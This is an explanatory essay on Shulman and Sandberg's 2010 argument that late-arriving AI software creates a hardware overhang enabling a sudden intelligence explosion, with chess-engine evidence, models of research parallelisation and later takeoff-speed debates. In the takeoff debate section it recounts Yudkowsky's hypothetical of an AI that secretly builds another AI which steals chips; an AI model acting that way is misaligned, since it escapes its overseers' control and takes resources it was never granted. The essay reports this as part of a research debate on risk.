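# Shulman and Sandberg's "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" and the hardware overhang

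## The hardware argument and why software might lag behind

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) is a conference paper by Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. It discusses how the arrival date of human-level AI relates to the abruptness of what follows. Human-level AI here means software that can do broadly any intellectual work a human can, including AI research. They presented the paper in October 2010 at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich. The next day, Sandberg explained its reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

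The conclusion depends on whether enough computing power or the right algorithms become available last. If progress is hardware-limited, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest computer its builders can afford. If progress is software-limited, computers will have grown well past the needs of a single such AI by the time the right algorithms are found. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang", which the AI's owners could immediately use to run many copies, or a faster or larger version. He and Shulman therefore expected human-level AI to arrive fairly gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late.

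The "singularity" in the title is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg started from an older forecast, which Sandberg called the "hardware argument". His version has three premises. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, will bring cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, for example, 2040. Such processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. The explosion therefore comes by 2070. In the abstract of their paper, Shulman and Sandberg gave a shorter version that leaves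 out the explosion. It has cheap brain-scale computing arriving "within the next several decades", the software taking two more decades, and human-level AI probably arriving before 2060.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated numbers for the first premise in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Based on the trend in prices, Moravec expected machines that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

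His figure assumes that efficient programs can replace nerve tissue everywhere at the same rate as in the retina, and experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and another suspected that they fell short by as much as a factor of ten billion. Sandberg found the first premise "pretty plausible".

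Moravec supported the second premise, that software should follow the hardware within a few decades, by arguing that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. Programs for reading printed text, for instance, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, but programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. He blamed the field's poor record on a shortage of computing power. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI research groups multiplied while their budgets tightened, and the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely the power of an insect.

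Shulman and Sandberg also cited the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whose views fit the second premise less well. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, priced the hardware equivalent of a brain at about ten million dollars and expected the price to halve every four years. But his timetable started with a general theory of problem solving, which he called "the most critical bottleneck" and thought could take 1 to 50 years to develop. Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 largely on the hardware trend. But in the same essay, seventeen years before Shulman and Sandberg's talk, he also outlined the software-limited case. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than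 the brain.

Sandberg rated the third premise "moderately plausible", since people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and since evolution did not shape humans for AI research. Solomonoff had offered a small mathematical model of this step. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on AI computers. Then

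d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first equation turns money into artificial researchers. The second makes hardware improve faster as researchers multiply, and *A* = (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, reproduces a doubling every four years for a community that stays at its original size. Combining the two gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*,

and for any positive *R* its solution reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff took the case of ten million dollars a year, starting in about 2025, when he expected ten thousand brain-equivalents to cost 100 million dollars. That makes *R* equal to 0.1 and the time about 11 years. He did not take the infinity literally, but thought at least a hundredfold growth very likely over those years. All the progress in his equations is progress in hardware, and twice as many researchers always make it come twice as fast.

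### Critics of the second premise

Sandberg named three critics who thought that good hardware would not soon lead to the software: Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers. Lanier, a computer scientist, argued from everyday programs in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay that the website Edge published in 2000. Indexing his files had taken an hour on his old laptop, but ten years later it ran overnight on a far faster one. He explained that many algorithms need much more than twice the work when a problem doubles in size. One part of a system may also improve more slowly than the others and limit the whole system's speed, as the connection to his hard disk had done. Large programs also accumulate old code that was written in different contexts and is full of small incompatibilities. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual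 achievements that nobody could foresee.

His examples come from software that people write line by line. Moravec had already observed that learning takes over from hand-crafting as machines get faster, and learning lets cheap hardware produce abilities that programmers don't have to write themselves. Still, Vinge came to share much of Lanier's worry. In notes from 2003 to a later edition of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he called a failure to master software complexity the strongest argument against a singularity. He half-jokingly proposed a law for such a world, that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Every tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to software's maximum effectiveness, and a billionfold gain would add only nine times that amount.

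Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the objection most directly. The history of AI suggested to him that software was the biggest bottleneck, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he concluded that hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100. He disputed the hardware argument's timing, and Shulman and Sandberg expected that if human-level AI arrived late, with software as the last input, it would arrive suddenly.

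The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected a longer wait. In Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder's *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (2008), he doubted that Moore's law would let the inventor Ray Kurzweil achieve his goal of copying human minds into computers within decades, and guessed "Centuries, at least". He was talking mainly about scanning and copying brains. He also said he was no futurologist and openly found the prospect repugnant, so the interview offers more of a judgement than an argument. By 2023 he had changed his mind and thought AI would soon eclipse human beings.

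### Serial bottlenecks

Much of the 2010 talk was about the evidence on whether better hardware makes AI better. Sandberg found the link "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many domains. Faster machines had brought striking gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. They let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms by trial and error, and the growth of the computer industry drew more clever people into the field. But software improvements often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but Sandberg saw no equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

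The comparison is suggestive, but hardware and intelligence have no common scale, so nobody can say how much intelligence a billionfold gain in hardware should have produced. Moravec's history also fits a rival explanation for AI's poor results, which is that hardware limited the field. If AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS until 1990, they missed most of the hardware gain in the first half of the period. By his figures, they had 500 MIPS by 1998, still 200,000 times less than his estimate for a brain. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later drew a broader conclusion from such evidence and used it to argue against an intelligence explosion. According to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, he holds that intelligence grows less than in proportion to hardware.

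Sandberg himself thought that AI suffers from serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen one after another no matter how many people and machines are available. The necessary inventions are rare, and some of the insight and effort behind them does not scale with the size of the field. He wrote that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Experiments also take time to design and run, and the next step has to wait for the results.

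If research speed grows as *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is the parallelisation exponent, the large team produces 10,000^λ units of progress in one year and the small team produces 10 × 1,000^λ in ten years. The large team therefore makes 10^(λ−1) times as much progress as the small team. If λ is 1, as in Solomonoff's model, the teams tie. If λ is 0.5, the large team gets about a third as far, and making the field twenty times larger speeds research up only about 4.5 times. Sandberg gave no value for λ, but his example requires one below 1. If he was right, the software would come slowly and intermittently, perhaps unpredictably, while computers kept getting cheaper.

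### Chess as a test

Chess allows a cleaner comparison of hardware with software because old programs still run and the Elo rating puts players and programs on one scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec credited the forty years of progress behind that win partly to a handful of good ideas but mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves machines could examine.

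Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, looked for the slowest machine on which modern software would play chess as well as Kasparov. Hippke, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. It reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop processor from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke corrected this to a home computer from 1997, after matching the program to old processors by the number of positions they could search per second, a more direct measure than MIPS. PC programs running on the home computers of their own day did not play that well until about 2006, so Stockfish 8 could match the 2006 programs on hardware roughly ten years older.

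The result also weakens one of Moravec's checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply roughly that fraction of his brainpower to chess. If a home computer of the same year could have played as well, the 3 million MIPS figure reflects Deep Blue's search method more than the computing power chess requires.

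But a new program may owe part of its advantage to being designed for bigger machines. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) after a discussion with Shulman. He wanted to know how far a massive research effort could improve software, which required separating real improvement from adaptation to larger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two tests. The first runs the old program on its own hardware and measures how little computing the new one needs to match it. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and measures how much computing the old one needs to catch up. A much larger ratio between the two programs' computing needs in the second test would be a sign of adaptation.

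Hippke took up the challenge in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computing, though that figure comes from ten games at a single speed. The near-equal ratios suggest little adaptation over those eight years. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in the same period, so software contributed more than hardware did. Hippke estimates that better algorithms explain 50 to 70% of the gain in rating.

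The gap was wider over a longer span. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, had to search 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play at the same level. On equal modern hardware, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish and won none. Hippke calculated that Rebel on a 1994 processor was 1,215 rating points behind Stockfish on a 2020 computer. Modern hardware closed only 274 of those points, which leaves 77% of the progress to algorithms. Algorithms account for a larger share here than between the two versions of Stockfish, partly because extra computing gives diminishing returns. In the tests of Stockfish 8, halving the computing lowered its rating by 14 points at the top of the range and 335 at the bottom. Hippke did not measure how much computing Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full strength, so Christiano's question remains open for the longer period.

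Some readers of Christiano's post doubted that chess can stand for AI in general. One objected that he had picked a field where many small tricks add up to steady progress, whereas in other fields a single discovery can cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that progress in machine learning also comes from many small tricks, and that evidence from several fields is better than none. Another reader pointed to Go, where a modern program on one processor core beats old programs on large clusters. Its strength comes from neural networks, which nobody could have trained on the computers of twenty years earlier. In Go, new hardware made the new software possible, much as the second premise of the hardware argument requires. The development of ordinary chess programs also depends on plentiful computing because, according to Hippke, developers test their changes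 to the code by having the program play thousands of fast games.

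## How spare hardware would speed up an intelligence explosion

A hardware overhang begins to build when a project can afford a machine powerful enough to run one human-level AI but nobody knows how to program it. Each year, the same money buys more computing power. When the program is ready, its owners can use the surplus to run more copies, run the AI faster or give it greater intellectual power. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg treated the AI's "effective intelligence" as proportional to the amount of fast hardware it has, however the owners use that hardware. If the AI does AI research, greater effective intelligence makes the intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

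Nobody can copy a trained scientist, so each generation has to educate its experts from scratch. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2011) treated copying as central to an intelligence explosion. Once one AI has mastered an important field, he argued, its owners can copy it to create a community of experts immediately.

In the hardware-limited case there is little room for copies of the first AI. Sandberg imagined it filling the future equivalent of Google's servers or of the supercomputer Sequoia. To run a second copy, the owners would have to double their hardware or wait for prices to fall, so at first the explosion could go no faster than hardware grew. Loosemore similarly thought that a massive effort could produce perhaps hundreds of top supercomputers, but probably not a million in a couple of years. He suggested that an AI might take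 five years to double its intelligence if it needed an expensive machine of unusual design and its owners moved slowly, but perhaps only two months if it ran as open-source software on ordinary computers. He added that a need for supercomputers would dampen only the early stages, because the AIs would help design better hardware and their numbers would then grow faster. Solomonoff's equations describe this kind of start, with money buying artificial researchers who gradually speed up hardware progress.

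Sandberg therefore expected an early singularity to begin at roughly the pace of Moore's law, and he found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. The argument is a reason to doubt that society will have plenty of time just because AI software is so difficult to develop.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the surplus builds up. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every *T* years, and the software for human-level AI arrives *d* years after a project could first afford the hardware to run one copy. By then, the same budget can run 2^(*d*/*T*) copies. The results below assume that *T* is two years and that research speed grows as *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of copies.

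| Delay of software | Copies on the same budget | Research speed relative to one copy, λ = 1 | Research speed relative to one copy, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | 32 | about 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 |

An AI that arrived with no delay would also reach 1,024 copies after twenty years, if its owners kept replacing their machines on the same budget. The delay makes the copies appear more suddenly but does not increase their number on a given date. Instead of having twenty years to get used to the copies as their number grew from two to four to eight and beyond, people would face all 1,024 at once.

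Comparing the surplus with a single copy overstates the speedup, however, because the AI joins a field that already employs many people. Suppose that 10,000 human researchers of the same ability are at work. Another 1,024 copies enlarge the workforce by about a tenth, and with λ at 0.5 research goes only about 5% faster. A forty-year delay would give about a million copies and make research about ten times as fast. The surplus speeds up research sharply only if it is large compared with the whole human field, which takes a long delay or a very large budget.

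*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers one company's chips could replace. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten allowed in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost about as much to run as current systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even the low end of the range, two million, would far outnumber them.

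### Copies and serial bottlenecks

Serial bottlenecks gave Sandberg a reason to expect late software. If they slow human researchers, they may slow artificial ones too, which would make the surplus hardware less valuable. With λ at 1, a twenty-year delay makes research 1,024 times as fast as with one copy. With λ at 0.5, the same speedup requires about a million copies and a forty-year delay. A low λ makes a long delay more likely, which allows more copies, but it also means that extra copies speed up research less.

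Estimates of λ for AI research differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that it is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, an average of estimates for three subfields of AI. At that value, 1,024 copies would work about 16,000 times as fast as one. The 1.40 figure is based on counts of the people who published papers in each subfield, which are a rough proxy for research labour. Chan and colleagues warn that the evidence for such models comes from economies growing by a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour.

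The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that any constant λ can hold so far outside experience. Even a λ of 0.5 would let a lab make research as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers, which Trammell considers implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing their work and combining the results. Copies of one AI may start with an advantage in coordinating their work, since they can share code, memories of earlier work and experimental records without years of training. But they also tend to make the same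 mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

The ability of each AI matters as well as the number of copies. Tadepalli objects that models with a single measure of research labour imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some problems need an exceptional researcher, a thousand copies of an ordinary one may never solve them. The owners would do better to use the surplus hardware for a more capable AI, provided they know how to turn extra computing into ability. Sandberg treats effective intelligence as proportional to hardware and does not address this question.

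The best reply to the serial objection is that an AI can also think faster. Suppose that the owners in the example could divide their surplus freely between copies and speed, and that λ is 0.5. At normal speed, 1,024 copies do 32 times as much research as one copy. Thirty-two copies at 32 times normal speed do 181 times as much, and a single copy at 1,024 times normal speed does 1,024 times as much. A fast thinker gets through the serial steps more quickly, so a low λ no longer matters. Loosemore thought such speeds realistic because neurons exchange signals only once every millisecond, and electronic parts would let a brain-like AI run much faster than that. He called a thousandfold speedup conservative.

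More chips do not always buy more speed, though. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the limit for language models, which must finish each token before they start the next. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Splitting the model among *N* chips shortens the reading, but the chips also have to exchange results in every layer of the network, and this takes longer as *N* grows. In simplified form, the time per token is

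2*a*(√*N* − 1) + *b*/*N*,

where *b* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and *a* is the time a message takes between neighbouring chips, multiplied by the number of exchanges per token. The total is lowest when *N* equals (*b*/*a*)^(2/3). Beyond that point extra chips make the model slower, whatever the owners are willing to pay. In 2024 the fastest provider using standard Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, at about 150 tokens a second. By Erdil's calculation that was already within a factor of two of the maximum. Better chips raise the maximum, but memory eight times as fast only roughly halves the shortest possible time unless the links between chips improve too. For AI built like today's language models, then, most of a large surplus would have to go into copies.

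Some experiments also take a fixed time. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, even instantaneous thought can make it at most ten times as fast. Training runs are the clearest case in AI research. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. More computing power allows more experiments to run at once, but Trammell points out that each experiment still contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. The experiments also compete with the copies for computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists two main obstacles to rapid progress, one of which is that a fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once.

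Loosemore expected cleverer researchers to find quicker experiments. He argued that companies complain about scarce, expensive scientists, not about nature being too slow. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of talent and of experimental speed at the same time, so he placed the limits on experiments "further up the road, out of sight". Trammell agrees that a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint. But today's shortage is weak evidence about what would limit a field with a thousand times as many researchers, and a sudden surplus of AI copies would quickly bring research much closer to the experimental limits that Loosemore considered distant.

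A late arrival could still do harm even if AI research had a serial bottleneck. The copies could do other work that is easier to divide, such as writing software or running businesses, so their sudden arrival would be an abrupt change even if the next generation of AI took years to develop.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that AI will arrive late and suddenly depends on several assumptions, and someone who expects it to arrive late but gradually can reject any of them.

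The most obvious assumption is that hardware keeps improving until the software is ready. If price-performance doubled every four years instead of every two, a twenty-year delay would yield 32 copies instead of 1,024. If progress stopped as soon as one copy became affordable, there would be no surplus, however long the software took.

The AI's owners must also be able to use the hardware. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, includes this condition in *Hardware overhang*, which defines an overhang as large quantities of computing that people can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. The world's total computing power is therefore a poor measure of the overhang. Much of it is in phones and home computers, whose slow connections would make them ill suited to running a large model, because the model's chips must exchange results for every token. Data centres are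 easier to convert, but their owners may have other customers. To run 20 million AI researchers, for instance, OpenAI would have to take most of its chips away from its users. A project that has to order new machines will get its copies of the AI over months or years.

For spare hardware to speed up an intelligence explosion, the first AI must also leave some of it unused. In the example, one copy needs the same amount of computing whenever the software arrives. If the first working program were a thousand times less efficient than that, the surplus built up over twenty years would run only one copy. This is a serious possibility because builders can often make up for poor algorithms with more computing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov on a supercomputer, although later software could have played as well on a home computer from the year of the match. If AI projects work the same way, they will reach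 human level as soon as their biggest machines can compensate for crude software. The first AI will then use nearly all their hardware, even though better software could have reached human level years earlier.

The overhang might then appear soon afterwards, as researchers made the program more efficient. This possibility also weakens Sandberg's conclusion that an early arrival would be gradual. He tied the early stages to hardware growth, but better algorithms can also let more copies run on the same chips. An intelligence explosion driven by such gains on a roughly fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the AI research a given amount of computing can do on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At the central rate, the number of copies would double every nine months without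 any new hardware, compared with every two years in the example, so an AI that arrived early could still have a fairly fast start.

Finally, the argument assumes that human-level ability arrives all at once. If it arrives in parts, companies start using the spare hardware before AI reaches human level, and AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. That is closer to what has happened. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent to more than 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Owners could still switch their chips to a better AI overnight, but the jump would be smaller because the new AI would replace systems that already did much of the work.

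Tadepalli's model allows a rough calculation of how much spare hardware would help if AI could do only some research tasks. These tasks depend on one another, and people must do those that AI cannot. With Tadepalli's central value for how well work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another, an AI that could do half of the tasks would raise research output to at most six times what the human staff could produce alone, even with unlimited computing. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Spare hardware would therefore become useful gradually, as AI learned the remaining tasks. The change could still be quick if AI learned the last of them within a few months.

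### Policy conclusions

Sandberg considered sharp, unpredictable singularities dangerous. After a long run of disappointments, a few insights might fit together and set off an intelligence explosion almost at once. Most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the AIs "docile". The first group to succeed would gain a large advantage, which would tempt competitors to cut corners on safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations, perhaps even small teams, afford to build a superhuman AI.

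Sandberg thought that if AI seemed to be making little progress apart from an occasional advance, it might be important to have protections in place before a late breakthrough. Researchers would need to recognise the risk, and there would have to be incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, which would directly reduce the hardware surplus. But he doubted that any of this would happen. He thought most groups would not see the breakthrough coming, and few people would have a reason to maintain expensive defences against something that looks unlikely. He also questioned whether anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

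*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers the opposite approach to hardware, in which large, well-funded AI teams spend heavily to stay at the frontier, so that one of them would probably build the first superhuman AI as soon as the hardware allowed it. This would also leave less spare hardware, but it might bring AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The essay concedes that the net effect could easily be harmful.

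Sandberg's other two proposals were meant to bring the singularity forward to a time when hardware was still scarce. One was to remove the software limits on AI early, which he expected to be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. The other was to pursue brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. He thought emulation depended more on hardware and less on rare insights, and that more work on scanning and the relevant neuroscience could speed it up immediately. He also believed emulations would be more docile than AI.

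Emulation can produce an overhang too. If the neuroscience were the hard part, computers would keep getting cheaper while scientists worked on it, and many copies of the first successful emulation could run immediately. Work on emulation might also reveal how thinking works and so lead to AI before emulation succeeded. Sandberg considered that a relatively good outcome, because the AI would come early, while hardware still limited it, and people would have more time to make it safe.

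## How the argument shaped the debate on takeoff speed

Shulman had worked out part of the argument two years before the Munich talk. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Shulman contributed guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson had described a company that develops brain emulations and starts selling them once they cost less than human workers. Shulman replied that the company would do better to set its emulations to work on the emulation software. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent on the design, *h* the available hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge makes the software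 more efficient, so *e* depends on *s*, and

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Shulman argued that a software improvement leads to an intelligence explosion if there is enough hardware for it to add many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. With little hardware, the same improvement adds few researchers, and diminishing returns may cancel the gain. A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large part of the country's server farms. Millions of copies of the AI would then take over work on which a few thousand people had already been making progress.

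The post explains what a large stock of hardware does, but omits the other half of the 2010 argument, that the stock is large because the software came late. It also slightly overstates the effect of hardware. If *e* grows as *s*^*r* for some constant *r*, and emulations do all the research, ten times the hardware takes the project through the same history ten times as fast, but growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Hardware affects more than the pace only while people still do most of the research, because a handful of emulations then adds little to the total.

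Hanson objected that although a profitable product makes its maker wealthy, anyone with wealth can invest in research. The company would also forgo rent on every emulation it kept in the laboratory. Shulman answered that only the first company would know how to make cheap emulations, so its money would buy much more research than its rivals' would. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. Research as a whole could speed up either way, since rented emulations can do research too.

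James Miller, another guest, described something close to the hardware-limited case. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, just long enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone would then expect Moore's law to make emulations cheap, and that expectation would change the world years before the emulations did.

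### From the paper to *Superintelligence*

The 2010 paper soon influenced other writing on AI. In their 2011 abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom cited it for the claim that software-limited AI might run far faster than human thought from the start. They thought most AI researchers suspected that software was the bottleneck. They separately said that AIs would multiply until another copy would earn less than its computing cost. In a 2012 chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon added that a software bottleneck may delay AI but make it more dangerous.

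Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many more readers to the hardware overhang. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on takeoff, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it was shorter than that. He also described a "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Spare hardware would bring the crossover closer, because more copies of the AI could start work at once.

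Other texts resemble the paper but contain no evidence that it influenced them. AI Impacts' definition of hardware overhang doesn't mention Shulman and Sandberg, but it contrasts the same two cases. In the case without an overhang, the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* comes close to Sandberg's advice to get AI early, on the grounds that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later.

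### Weaker AI first

Paul Christiano made the main case against a sudden jump in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. In his view, it also means that AI changes the world sooner, because the changes begin before superintelligence. A slow takeoff would also leave less spare hardware for a sudden jump, since weaker AI would already be using it.

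Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours but no technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Because AI developers do try to make their systems useful, he expected AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He also thought human evolution supported his view. Natural selection can't have added many genes in the time available, so a modest change in design must be able to produce a very broad gain in ability.

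Yudkowsky expected weaker AI to have little effect on world output, since, for example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes most of the time. He thought growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. In one of his scenarios, a company sees an AI improve itself and gives it ten times as much computing power. The next version secretly builds another AI, which steals more chips. Spare hardware makes both the tenfold increase and the theft possible.

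His examples show that gradual technical progress can have abrupt effects, which is all he claimed for them. They don't show how likely such effects are for AI. The rise in AI-written code at Anthropic fits Christiano's account, but his forecast was about the whole economy, and Yudkowsky's view allows for useful AI that barely affects economic growth.

### Takeoff as a calculation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate practically all of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins, so AI could approach human level gradually and still advance quickly beyond it. Davidson credited Shulman with many of the report's core ideas, though that doesn't show how much he took from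 the 2010 paper.

The model measures progress in "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy, the report's publisher, describes as a combination of computing power and the quality of AI algorithms. The two are multiplied, so algorithms that are ten times better count for as much as ten times more computing power. AI reaches human level when the product is large enough, and it makes little sense to ask which input came last. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, describes a feedback loop. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research, and both lead to still better AI.

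*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of Davidson's report, gives his forecast as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The reviewer compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too dangerous to ski down.

Davidson's results also complicate Sandberg's claim that takeoff will be gradual if AI arrives early. His central estimate was that training human-level AI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If it took only 10^31, AI would arrive earlier and the takeoff would be faster, with about a 40% chance of lasting less than a year. Sandberg's early project could not speed up because it was already using all of the biggest computer it could afford, whereas developers who get close to human level while their budgets are still small can buy more chips.

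Shulman's view had moved in a similar direction. In 2010 he and Sandberg had treated human-level AI as the trigger for an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that weaker systems would have to start the explosion and that human-level AI would come deep into it.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson's takeoff model includes growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) leaves it out to find out whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. It starts from AI that can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing than running one, so the hardware that trains a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. Even a developer that strained its budget to train such an AI would therefore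 have enough hardware to run many copies of it.

In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers. Later doublings need more papers, because the easy discoveries come first.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Months | Papers needed if progress explodes | Months |
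|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

The number of researchers doubles each time. Progress slows down if the number of papers needed more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles. In the second case, if the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 2/(1 − 0.75), or eight months.

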